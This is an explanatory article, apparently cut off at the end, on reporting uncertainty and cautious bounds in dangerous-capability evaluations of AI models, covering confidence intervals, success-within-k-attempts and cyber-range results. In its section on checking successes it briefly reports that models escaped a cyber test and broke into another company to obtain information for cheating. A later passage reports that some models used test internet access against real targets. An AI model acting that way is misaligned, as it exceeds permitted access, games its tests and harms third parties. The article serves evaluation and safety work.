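# Reporting uncertainty and cautious bounds in evaluations of dangerous AI capabilities

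## What these evaluations report and why the choice of figure matters

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into a company's network, making a biological weapon, or speeding up AI research. This differs from testing whether the model behaves as its developers intend. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), distinguishes the two because an obedient model can be dangerous if it obeys a criminal, and a disobedient model can be harmless.

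Many of these tests consist of tasks that the model attempts several times. Each attempt is a run, and the success rate is the share of runs in which the model completes the task. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a test called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended corporate network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack. It did so in 3 of its 10 runs and averaged 22 of the 32 steps.

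Developers do much of the testing themselves, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Outside bodies do some of it, including AISI, which gets access to some models before launch, and METR, a research non-profit that estimates the length of the software tasks a model can complete.

Developers publish the results in a system card, a report released with the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) groups its biological tests by capability threshold, a level of ability at which the developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards. One set of tests is for the threshold OpenAI calls "High", and another is for "Critical". *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages from the card in which OpenAI concludes that both of its new models meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and the High threshold for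 biology and chemistry, and that it has applied its strongest safeguards yet.

A rating can also come with limits on who can use the model. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reported that OpenAI raised the cyber rating of a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, from High to Critical and gave first access to selected security teams. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 says the company treats the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with novel ones, and keeps its expanded biological safeguards in place. The word "treat" is apt because someone has to decide from a range of test results which side of a threshold to put the model on, and that decision can depend on which figure they see.

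### One success in ten runs

Suppose that a model completes a hacking task in 1 of 10 runs, and that the developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards once the success rate reaches 30%. Score each success 1 and each failure 0. The mean, or average, is 0.1, a success rate of 10%. The median is the middle result once the runs stand in order from worst to best, and here it is a failure. The best run is a success. (A percentile is the same idea as the median at some other point in the order: 90% of results lie at or below the 90th percentile, and the median is the 50th.)

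All of these figures describe the ten runs, but the developer wants to know the model's true success rate, the rate it would show over an endless series of such runs. A confidence interval is a range from a method that would contain the true value in a stated share of repeated studies, usually 95%. For 1 success in 10, the 95% interval runs from about 0.3% to 45%. At the lower rate, only about one in forty series of ten runs would produce one or more successes, and at the higher rate, only about one in forty would produce one or fewer. The ends of the interval, called the lower and upper bounds, are the lowest and highest values still compatible with the evidence at that level of confidence.

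| Figure quoted | Value | Set against a 30% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Median run | Failure | No danger in sight |
| Mean success rate | 10% | A third of the way there |
| Best run | Success | The model can do it, at an unknown rate |
| Lower bound (95%) | About 0.3% | Very far below |
| Upper bound (95%) | About 45% | Above |

Every row is a correct account of the same ten runs. The mean, 10%, is the natural central estimate, or single best figure. Anyone who sees only the mean will suppose that the model has to triple its success rate to reach the policy's 30% threshold. But a model whose true rate was exactly 30% would still produce one success or none in about 15% of ten-run series. These ten runs therefore do not rule out the threshold, which would mean showing, at a stated level of confidence, that the model is below it. Quoting 45% alone makes the model seem more capable than the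 evidence suggests, because 45% is the upper limit of what the evidence permits rather than the best estimate.

A developer that acts on the 10% when the true rate is 35% treats a dangerous model as safe (a miss), while one that acts on the 45% when the true rate is 10% treats a safe model as dangerous (a false alarm). Both mistakes do harm. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which acting too early can entrench measures that do not work and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

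Reports of the same evaluation can give very different figures. In December 2026 AISI announced that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, its simulation of a hardened company network. GPT-6.2 Astra needed "just over five hours", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), but its median run took 15.4 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The most likely explanation seems to be that five hours was the fastest run. A security team would plan very different response times depending on which figure it used.

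Charts can also mislead, because a shaded band can mean several things. In one chart in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the outer band covers the central 95% of results from repeated resampling of tasks and runs, which is roughly a confidence interval. Another chart in the same post shades the area between the worst and best runs. A worst-to-best range can only stay the same or widen as runs are added, while a confidence interval generally narrows, so a reader who confuses the two will misjudge how much AISI knows.

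### Two opposite meanings of "conservative"

The Jakarta Post quoted AISI as calling its Zero Energy findings "a conservative estimate" and saying they "should be read as a floor, not a ceiling". Conservative here means claiming only the ability that the models demonstrated, so if the estimate is wrong, the models are more capable than it suggests. Some AI safety researchers call evaluations in general conservatively biased in the same sense, because the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst the model could do, and so the tests tend to underestimate worst-case risk.

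An engineer who makes a conservative assumption about the load on a bridge assumes heavier lorries than anyone has seen on it. AI developers have been similarly cautious. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released new models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies added these safeguards even though nobody had shown that the models could give such help.

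A developer with one success in ten runs could correctly write either "conservatively, 0.3%" or "conservatively, 45%". It is safer to say which way an estimate is likely to be wrong. An estimate is cautious if any error is more likely to overstate the model's dangerous ability than understate it, and optimistic if the reverse is true. By these definitions, AISI's floor is an optimistic estimate, even though the announcement alarmed people. AISI avoided confusion by stating the direction of the likely error.

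### What a success proves and a failure does not

Many published figures are lower bounds because a model's successes are stronger evidence than its failures. If a model breaks into a network, testers know it has that ability, but if it fails, it may lack the ability or the testers may not have brought it out. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) therefore argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a model's abilities but not upper bounds.

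One example is a test of whether GPT-4 Turbo could exploit buffer overflows, a common kind of software flaw. The first testers got it to exploit 5% of them. Another team then gave the same model better scaffolding, the surrounding software that supplies a model with tools and organises its work, and the figure rose to 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. The gain came from better elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, extra attempts or further training. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, concludes that a claim about a model's abilities with no account of the elicitation is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

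Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, put the asymmetry into a formula. They place danger on a single scale, let $y_t$ stand for the model's true level, and take as their estimate $\hat{y}$ the highest level at which any test found the ability. Tests pitched above the true level always fail, so $\hat{y}$ can equal $y_t$ or fall short of it, but can never exceed it. How far short it falls depends on the sensitivity of the tests. If the sensitivity is a constant $k$ across the scale, a model that has passed a threshold $y^*$ goes undetected with probability

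$$\exp\left(-k\,(y_t - y^*)\right).$$

With $k = 1$, a model one unit past the threshold goes undetected 37% of the time, and a model three units past it 5% of the time. The units are arbitrary, but the formula implies that testers tend to discover a crossing only when the model is already some way past the threshold, and that this delay grows as the tests get less sensitive.

Failure to elicit a dangerous capability is still some evidence that the model lacks it. Barnett and Thiergart accept that, for misuse by people, a failed test is reassuring in principle if the testers are better than any likely attacker at drawing out the model's abilities, though they doubt that current tests meet this condition. A failure by a well-funded team using a version of the model that never refuses is much stronger evidence than a failure by one person who spends an afternoon using a chat interface.

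Successes also need checking. Help Net Security noted that a faulty router setting in Zero Energy let the models reach protected internal services without first taking over the outer machines, so AISI's result demonstrates an attack from a better starting position than AISI had intended. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a cyber test and broke into another company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat. A high score on that test would have been poor evidence of the skill it was built to measure, though the break-in was strong evidence of a different skill. The model by Bova and colleagues excludes such cases because it does not allow for tests that overstate the danger.

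### Three sources of uncertainty

*Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a template for reporting AI tests in which evaluators state which sources of uncertainty they considered and which they left out. The sources it lists include sampling, measurement, elicitation and variation between graders. For dangerous capabilities, most of the uncertainty comes from having few runs, from ability that the test missed, and from inferring real harm from a test score.

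When an evaluation has only a few runs, chance alone can move the result a long way up or down. A later version of Claude Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs, and the earlier version solved it in 3 of 10. The 95% intervals are about 26% to 88% and 7% to 65%, which overlap so much that these runs are weak evidence of any improvement. AISI had better evidence, because the later version also solved a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which the earlier one had failed to solve. The number of runs also matters when every run succeeds. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models succeeded in "every completed run". Three successes out of three would be compatible with a true rate as low as 29%, and ten out of ten with one as low as 69%.

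More runs narrow the interval. With 10 successes in 100 runs, it shrinks to about 5% to 18%, entirely below the hypothetical 30% threshold. A median solve of Zero Energy cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra, the slower and more expensive of the two models. At that price, a hundred runs would cost about $43,000, which is small compared with what is at stake.

More runs cannot correct for ability that the test missed. They only narrow the interval around a figure that is too low. In its regular cyber tests, AISI limits each task to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and says that this limit "understates what frontier models can do". It keeps the limit because it wants to compare models over time, and because without it the newest models succeed so often that AISI can no longer calculate the length of task they can handle. The limit is a sensible choice for tracking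 a trend but a bad one for ruling out a danger.

Even a perfectly measured test score can overstate or understate what a model would do in the real world. The simulated network Zero Energy had no human defenders, its builders had turned off one of Windows' main security features, and the models' safeguards were disabled. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre therefore warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. The Centre also pointed out that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones.

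The gap is even wider in biology, where CSIS compares two findings. In one study, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. (Odds are not probabilities: from a starting chance of 10%, that would mean about 34%.) In a laboratory trial with 153 participants, access to models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed the multi-step work. The trial shows that a written protocol is weak evidence that someone could produce the virus, though it does not show that the models were useless in the lab, just as a failed run does not show inability. Refusals also make risk harder to estimate. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, observes that a model may know hazardous facts and still decline to share them, so a knowledge score alone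 overstates risk, while a high refusal rate understates it if the few answers that get through are usable.

Testers can narrow this gap by making their tests more realistic, but only as far as safety allows. AISI used to give the models internet access in some cyber tests because a real attacker would have it. In a small number of runs, the models used that access against real targets. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests until it had tightened the controls (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). A test that is safe to run will usually differ from the attack it imitates, and someone has to judge how much the difference matters.

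## Choosing between the typical run, the average and the best run

An evaluator who runs a model several times on the same task has to combine the results into one figure to compare them with a threshold. Evaluators commonly report the median run, the mean success rate, or success within k attempts, which means that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The evaluator chooses k. For long tasks that break into steps, evaluators also report how far the model got, either averaged over the runs or in the best run alone.

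These figures can be very far apart. Suppose a test has 20 hacking tasks, the model has a 30% chance of completing each one on any attempt, and the evaluator allows five attempts per task. On average, the results would be:

| What counts as solving a task | Chance per task | Tasks solved out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Success in most runs (at least 3 of 5) | 16% | 3.3 |
| Average over all runs | 30% | 6 |
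| Success in at least 2 of 5 runs | 47% | 9.4 |
| Success in at least 1 of 5 runs | 83% | 16.6 |

The last row follows from the chance that all five attempts fail, which is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. An evaluator could truthfully report that this model solves about 3, 6 or 17 of the 20 tasks. The two-run rule comes from *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), which counts a task as "unlocked" only after two successes because a single one might be luck.

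If the model always solved six of the tasks and never solved the other 14, every row would give 6. A wide gap between the rows means that the model can do many of the tasks but not reliably, while a narrow gap means that it either solves a task reliably or can't solve it. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models could do more tasks in all six sets they tested, and in five sets the models also succeeded more often at the tasks they could do. An average can rise for either reason, but a new kind of attack poses a different problem for defenders than an old one that fails less often.

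### Calculating success within k attempts

Suppose the evaluator has $n$ runs, of which $c$ succeeded. The standard estimate of the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts would succeed is

$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The bottom of the fraction counts the ways to pick $k$ runs from the $n$, and the top counts the picks that contain only failures. With 3 successes in 10 runs and $k = 3$, 35 of the 120 possible picks contain only failures, so the estimate is $1 - 35/120$, or about 71%.

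The formula above avoids the bias in calculating $1 - 0.7^3$ from the measured rate of 30%, which gives 66%. That simpler method gives estimates that are too low on average, because errors in the measured rate do not cancel once the failure rate is raised to a power. But with only ten runs, the unbiased estimate is still very uncertain. The 95% interval of 7% to 65% for a single attempt becomes about 19% to 96% for three. The formula is also unreliable when $k$ is close to $n$. Any eight of these ten runs must include a success, so it gives 100% for $k = 8$, which is hardly believable. Estimating the chance of at least one success in ten attempts requires many more than ten runs.

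With several tasks, the evaluator should apply the formula to each task and then average the results. Applying it to the overall success rate can give an estimate that is far too high. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks at the first attempt and 68.7% within four, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. If every task had a 55.9% chance of success, four attempts would have solved 96% of them. The extra attempts solved only about 29% of the tasks Sol failed the first time, so it presumably had little or no chance on most of them. GPT-6 Astra rose from 88.0% to 99.2%, which means extra attempts solved about 93% of the tasks it first failed, so most of those failures were bad luck.

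### Which attacker the figure describes

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, advises evaluators in *Frontier Capability Assessments* to connect their results to specific threat models, which describe who would cause harm and how. The threat model also determines whether to report the typical run, the average or the best run.

An attacker looking for a flaw in a downloaded program can run a model on it a hundred times at home. Nobody notices the failures, and a working exploit is easy to recognise. For this attacker, the right figure is the probability of success within k attempts, where k is the number of attempts they can make. This figure is appropriate only if the attacker can retry with little effort or risk and can tell when an attempt has worked.

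McFadyen and colleagues tested how much the ability to recognise success matters by letting models submit answers repeatedly, with and without feedback on whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard questions from many academic fields, resubmission raised the success rate by 25.2 percentage points with feedback and by 9.3 without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, which asks models to fix problems in real software, the gains were 16.0 and 12.7 points. The scores without feedback were still generous, because a model got credit if any of its submissions was correct. Counting only the first or last submission, which is closer to ordinary use, lowered the results on most tests. The drop was largest on a set of medical questions, where models gave a good answer and then changed it.

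A novice who gets ten different biology lab protocols from a model, one of which works, may need weeks of lab work to tell which one it is. A success-within-ten figure would overstate how much the model helped this novice. An expert who could recognise the working protocol on sight would benefit much more from the same ten answers.

Retrying can also be dangerous for the attacker. An intruder who sets off an alarm may lose access to the network for good, so the single-run success rate is the better guide. Many cases lie in between, and a simple model shows how they relate. Let each attempt succeed with probability $p$, and let each failure get the attacker caught and shut out with probability $d$. An attacker who keeps going until one or the other happens succeeds with probability

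$$\frac{p}{p + d(1-p)}.$$

With a single-run success rate $p$ of 30%, an attacker who is never caught succeeds eventually. One who faces a 10% chance of capture after each failure succeeds 81% of the time, and at a 50% chance this falls to 46%. If every failure leads to capture, the attacker succeeds only 30% of the time. The model is crude because it assumes that attempts are independent and that defenders learn nothing from a failed attack they didn't trace. Still, it shows that choosing between the two statistics amounts to guessing $d$, the chance of capture after each failure, which tests without defenders can't measure. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue that cyber assessments probably need active defenders who can detect and counter an attack, though such tests are much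 more complex and expensive to build.

The average is the right figure for a government worried about criminals who attack a thousand companies once each. If 30% of attacks succeed, the government should expect about 300 victims. The median attack fails, so an estimate based on the median would be zero.

### Tokens and money

The number of attempts means little without the token budget for each one. AISI found that no model it tested could complete The Last Ones, its simulated network attack, with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a hundred attempts at 10 million tokens each might all have failed.

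McFadyen and colleagues tested this trade-off by holding the total budget fixed and spending it either on one long run or on ten short ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, the success rate averaged across models rose from 42% with one run to 61% with ten. On FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, it rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and the three newest models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. That comparison used only 12 problems, but it shows that a best-of-ten score is not necessarily the more cautious choice if the evaluator has to shorten each attempt to stay within the budget.

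Attackers have limited budgets, so cost per success is often more useful than either figure alone. It is the cost of a run divided by the success rate. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the price of a 100-million-token run at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. The last two are open weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. A model that cost $85 a run and succeeded 30% of the time would cost about $283 per success on average. An attacker who wanted a 95% chance of at least one success would have to budget for nine runs, or $765.

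Very cheap models are harder to judge. At $1.19 a run, $1,000 buys 840 attempts. A model with a success rate of only 0.5% would probably fail all ten runs of a typical evaluation, yet it would have an almost 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 840. Ten failures are therefore weak evidence of what a patient attacker could achieve with such a model. The true rate could also be zero. DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model that was not at the frontier for hacking, and if it always gets stuck at the same place, more attempts would not help.

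The typical run and the best run can also differ in time and cost. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* confirms that the five-hour figure for Zero Energy was the fastest of 12 runs. That run cost about $50, compared with $168 for the median run.

### Three readings of The Last Ones

The Last Ones is now a common benchmark, and its results show how much the choice of statistic can matter. It simulates a network of about 20 machines and has 32 sequential steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. In AISI's tests of April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished three times in ten, while Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never finished. In July, the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot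 AI (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps and finished once in ten attempts.

| Model | Average steps (of 32) | Attempts finished | Average steps in unfinished attempts | Estimated success within 3 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 | 16 | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 | About 15 | 30% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 22 | 3 of 10 | About 18 | 71% |

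The last two columns are calculated from the published figures. Kimi K3 and Opus 4.6 completed almost the same number of steps on average, but Kimi K3 took over the network once and Opus 4.6 never did. Mythos Preview's seven incomplete attempts averaged only about two steps more than Opus 4.6's overall average. Most of Mythos Preview's six-step lead came from its three complete attacks, so its average of 22 steps is a poor description of a typical attempt.

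Press coverage of the same result emphasized different figures. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* led with the best run, in which the model completed the 32-step attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reported the completion rate, noting that the model solved the test in "only three out of 10 attempts".

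The later version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts in AISI's tests, double the earlier version's completion rate, though the intervals overlap. The median run went from an unfinished attack to a complete one, but the best run didn't change, because both versions completed all 32 steps. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10 attempts in the same round of tests. By August, according to UK AISI / CAISI, four publicly released closed models had finished The Last Ones, so the best run no longer distinguished them. The strongest finished 6 and 7 of 10 attempts, and the leading American models averaged 28.5 steps.

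The average number of steps completed was more useful before April 2026, when every model's completion rate was zero and only partial progress could show which models were getting close. But a simple count treats every step as equal, whether it is a routine scan or the hardest part of the break-in. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, point out that averaging assumes each item is equally informative about ability, and they argue that evaluators should state such assumptions. One alternative is item response theory, which comes from the design of exams for people. It estimates how difficult each task is and how sharply it separates strong candidates from weak ones, so two models with the same average can receive different ability scores.

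A partial-credit score can also rise without the model ever doing the harmful thing. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon test that gives credit for stages in turning a software flaw into an attack. In none of the 41 tasks did it reach the final and most serious stage, running code of the attacker's choice. The strongest models reached that stage in 20 of the 41 tasks on average. A reader who saw only the 32% could easily think that Kimi K3 produced working attacks about a third of the time.

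### Do best-of-many figures exaggerate?

Some people object that almost any model looks capable if the evaluator allows enough attempts. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 63% chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts. Someone using it for ordinary work gets the first answer rather than the best of a hundred, and would find it close to useless. If a developer restricted the model because of that 63%, it could hinder legitimate users more than it hindered attackers.

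The objection is right about everyday ability, and it is decisive against any best-of-many figure that does not state the number of attempts, k. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports two kinds of figure. On one set of tasks, Astra's average success rate was 59%, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On another, Astra solved 20 of 22 challenges at least once. If all the challenges were equally hard, that second result would imply a single-run success rate of about 91% if Astra had one attempt at each challenge, 38% if it had five, or 21% if it had ten.

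But a dangerous-capability evaluation is usually meant to measure what an attacker could achieve. The first-attempt rate understates this when the attacker can retry and discard failures. The best answer to the objection is to report success within k attempts only where the attacker could plausibly make k attempts and recognise a success, and to give k, the token budget for each attempt and the single-run rate alongside it.

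Requiring two successes, as McFadyen and colleagues do, is a reasonable compromise for questions that a model might get right by guessing. It suits The Last Ones less well, because a model can't get through 32 steps of a network break-in by a lucky guess. Under that rule, Kimi K3 would count as unable to complete the attack, even though it succeeded in one of ten attempts.

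## Calculating a bound from a limited number of runs

Claude Opus 4.6 failed to finish The Last Ones in all ten of its attempts. Its true success rate may still be above zero, because a model with a 10% success rate would fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time. The evaluator can calculate the highest success rate at which ten straight failures would still be plausible.

### When every run fails

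Let $p$ be the true success rate. Each run fails with probability $1-p$, so if the runs are independent, all $n$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

If a model fails all ten runs, the upper bound on its success rate is 26%. At any higher rate, ten failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time, so the evaluator can rule those rates out at 95% confidence.

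The rule of three is a shortcut for the same calculation. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small $p$ the logarithm of $1-p$ is about $-p$, so the equation reduces to $p \approx 3/n$. After a hundred straight failures, the upper bound is therefore about 3%. With ten runs, the shortcut gives 30% instead of 26%. It always overestimates the bound, so it is safe for a quick check.

| Failures in a row | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Cost at $85 a run |
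|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | $850 |
| 20 | 14% | $1,700 |
| 59 | Just under 5% | About $5,000 |
| 299 | Just under 1% | About $25,000 |
| 2,995 | Just under 0.1% | About $255,000 |

Most developers can afford 59 runs at $85 each, AISI's price for a run of Claude Opus 4.6, but a 5% bound may not be reassuring. An attacker who could make 50 attempts, each with a 5% chance of success, would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

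The bounds in the table are one-sided, meaning that the whole 5% chance of error is at the upper end. A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so its upper end after ten failures is $1 - 0.025^{1/10}$, or 31%. Under the hypothetical policy with a 30% threshold, ten failures are enough to rule out the threshold with a one-sided bound but not with a two-sided interval. A model with a success rate of exactly 30% would fail ten times in a row with probability 2.8%, which is less than 5% but more than 2.5%.

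A one-sided bound suits an evaluator who only needs to know whether the model's rate could be above a threshold. A two-sided interval suits one who also wants to say how low the rate could be. The evaluator should choose between them before seeing the results and report which one was used, because "95%" could describe either. The confidence level is a separate choice that depends on how cautious the evaluator wants to be.

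### When some runs succeed

The 95% interval of 7% to 65% for Claude Mythos Preview, which finished three of its ten attempts in April 2026, is an exact binomial interval, also called a Clopper–Pearson interval. At its lower end, $p_L$, three or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time, and at its upper end, $p_U$, three or fewer would:

$$\sum_{i=3}^{10}\binom{10}{i}p_L^{\,i}(1-p_L)^{10-i}=0.025, \qquad \sum_{i=0}^{3}\binom{10}{i}p_U^{\,i}(1-p_U)^{10-i}=0.025.$$

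Standard software solves both equations and gives bounds of 6.7% and 65.2%. On this evidence alone, the model might finish anywhere from about one attempt in 15 to about two in three.

These calculations assume that the evaluator fixed the number of runs in advance. Suppose the true rate is exactly 30%, and the evaluator plans nine runs and will rule out a rate of 30% or higher if all nine fail. All nine will fail 4% of the time. But if one run succeeds, the evaluator adds five more and rules out a rate of 30% or higher if those five fail, since one success in 14 runs also gives a one-sided bound below 30%. Each calculation looks valid by itself, but the evaluator will wrongly clear the model 6.7% of the time while claiming an error rate of at most 5%.

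### Error bars for small samples

Many published evaluations use a simpler error bar. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error, which measures how far chance is likely to move an average from its true value. When each result is a success or a failure, the standard error is $\sqrt{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})/n}$, where $\bar{s}$ is the measured success rate and $n$ is the number of results. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of $\bar{s}$. This method relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. Miller suggests that new tests have at least 1,000 questions, and the approximation works well with that many.

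Evaluations of dangerous capabilities may have ten runs or 20 tasks. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that the approximation fails at such sizes, and the ten-run examples bear them out:

| 95% two-sided interval | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0% to 0% | −9% to 29% | 2% to 58% |
| Exact binomial | 0% to 31% | 0.3% to 45% | 7% to 65% |
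| Wilson | 0% to 28% | 2% to 40% | 11% to 60% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.2% to 28% | 2% to 41% | 11% to 61% |

After ten failures in ten runs, the normal approximation gives an interval containing only zero, as if the success rate were known exactly. After one success in ten, the interval includes impossible negative rates, and its upper end of 29% would rule out the 30% threshold, which is well inside the exact interval. Even with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time in simulations by Bowyer and colleagues. Bootstrapping, which resamples the observed results, also produced intervals that were too narrow. It can't work at all after ten failures in ten runs, because every resample also contains only failures.

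Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which is a better approximation, or a Bayesian interval, and consider the exact interval wider than necessary. That advice is sensible for comparing models, but the extra width is worth having when ruling out a danger, because the exact method's error rate never exceeds the stated one. The Wilson interval's error rate can exceed it. After ten failures in ten runs, the Wilson interval's upper end is 27.8%, but a model with that true success rate would fail ten times in a row 3.9% of the time, which is more than the stated 2.5%.

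A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each success rate is before the test, and updates it with the results. With a uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally plausible, $c$ successes in $n$ runs give the distribution $\text{Beta}(1+c,\ 1+n-c)$. The range that holds the middle 95% of this distribution is a credible interval. Given the model and the prior, it has a 95% probability of containing the true rate, which a confidence interval does not guarantee.

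The prior matters most when the runs are few and all fail. Ten failures with a uniform prior give a one-sided upper bound of 24%. A developer who already doubted that the model could do the task might use a prior equivalent to 19 earlier failures, and the same ten runs would give a bound of 9.5%. This prior is legitimate if the 19 failures happened on a comparable model and task. If they represent only the developer's doubt, the bound is partly an opinion, so readers need to know the prior.

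Credible intervals have the practical advantage that the evaluator can keep sampling. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) proposes adding runs until the interval reaches a width chosen in advance, which concentrates runs on the tasks with the greatest uncertainty. The field has not settled on one approach. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which presents a software package for small evaluations, adopts a mainly non-Bayesian framework but acknowledges that one of the intervals it recommends is an argument for Bayesian methods. It considers either framework much better than the common practice of reporting no uncertainty.

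### Why a hundred runs may not be a hundred pieces of evidence

Ten runs of The Last Ones are ten pieces of evidence about how often a model finishes it. They are much weaker evidence about network attacks in general, because every run uses the same simulated network. If one step requires a trick the model doesn't know, the model may fail a thousand times on this network and still succeed on a different one.

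Miller treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger population of similar questions. If a test has $n$ tasks and the model attempts each one $K$ times, the variance of its average score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\text{Var}(x) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{K}\right).$$

$\text{Var}(x)$ is how much the true success rate varies from task to task, and $\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]$ is the average variance between runs of the same task. Extra runs shrink only the second term. In Miller's worked example, the true success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, which makes the two quantities 1/12 and 1/6, so repetition can remove at most two-thirds of the estimate's variance (the square of its standard error). In that example, 100 runs, five on each of 20 tasks, would provide only as much information as 43 different tasks attempted once each. Unlimited runs of the same 20 tasks would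 provide as much as 60 such tasks.

Different tasks can also overlap. An evaluator might build five hacking tasks around the same faulty program, and a model that understands the program could solve all five. Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, which adds up how far the scores in each group of related questions lie above or below the average, and only then squares the totals:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c} D_c^2}, \qquad D_c = \sum_{i \in c}(s_i - \bar{s}).$$

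Here $n$ is the number of questions, $s_i$ is the score on question $i$, and $D_c$ is the total for group $c$. When a model tends to do well or badly on a whole group together, the differences add up instead of cancelling out, and the error grows. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the clustered error was three times the ordinary one, so the test was only about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions. METR also has to account for related tasks when calculating its time-horizon intervals.

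This correction needs many groups to work. Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered standard errors were still too small in small tests, and that of the methods they tried, only a hierarchical Bayesian model was reliable at every size. Such a model gives each group of questions its own success rate $\theta_t$ and assumes that these rates vary around an overall rate $\theta$:

$$\theta_t \sim \text{Beta}\big(d\theta,\ d(1-\theta)\big).$$

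The hierarchical model estimates $d$ from the results. A large $d$ means that the groups are similar, so results from one group help to estimate the rates in the others. A small $d$ means that the groups differ and the overall rate is more uncertain. AISI's HiBayES framework (2025) is for hierarchical models of this sort. These models pull unusual results towards the average, which is a drawback for safety work. If an AI model does well only on the most dangerous group of tasks, the evaluator should report that group's own interval too.

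If every run fails, the clustered formula gives zero and the results contain no information about how similar the tasks are, so it is safest to count tasks instead of runs. Suppose a model fails all five attempts at each of 20 tasks. Counting 100 independent runs gives an upper bound of 3%, while counting 20 tasks gives 14%. The 14% bound applies to the share of similar tasks that the model would solve at least once in five attempts, and the model's average success rate can't be higher than that share. Neither bound accounts for errors that shift every run's result in the same direction, such as an unhelpful prompt. Jo and Wilson treat these errors as systematic shifts, not noise.

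### Success rates too small to observe

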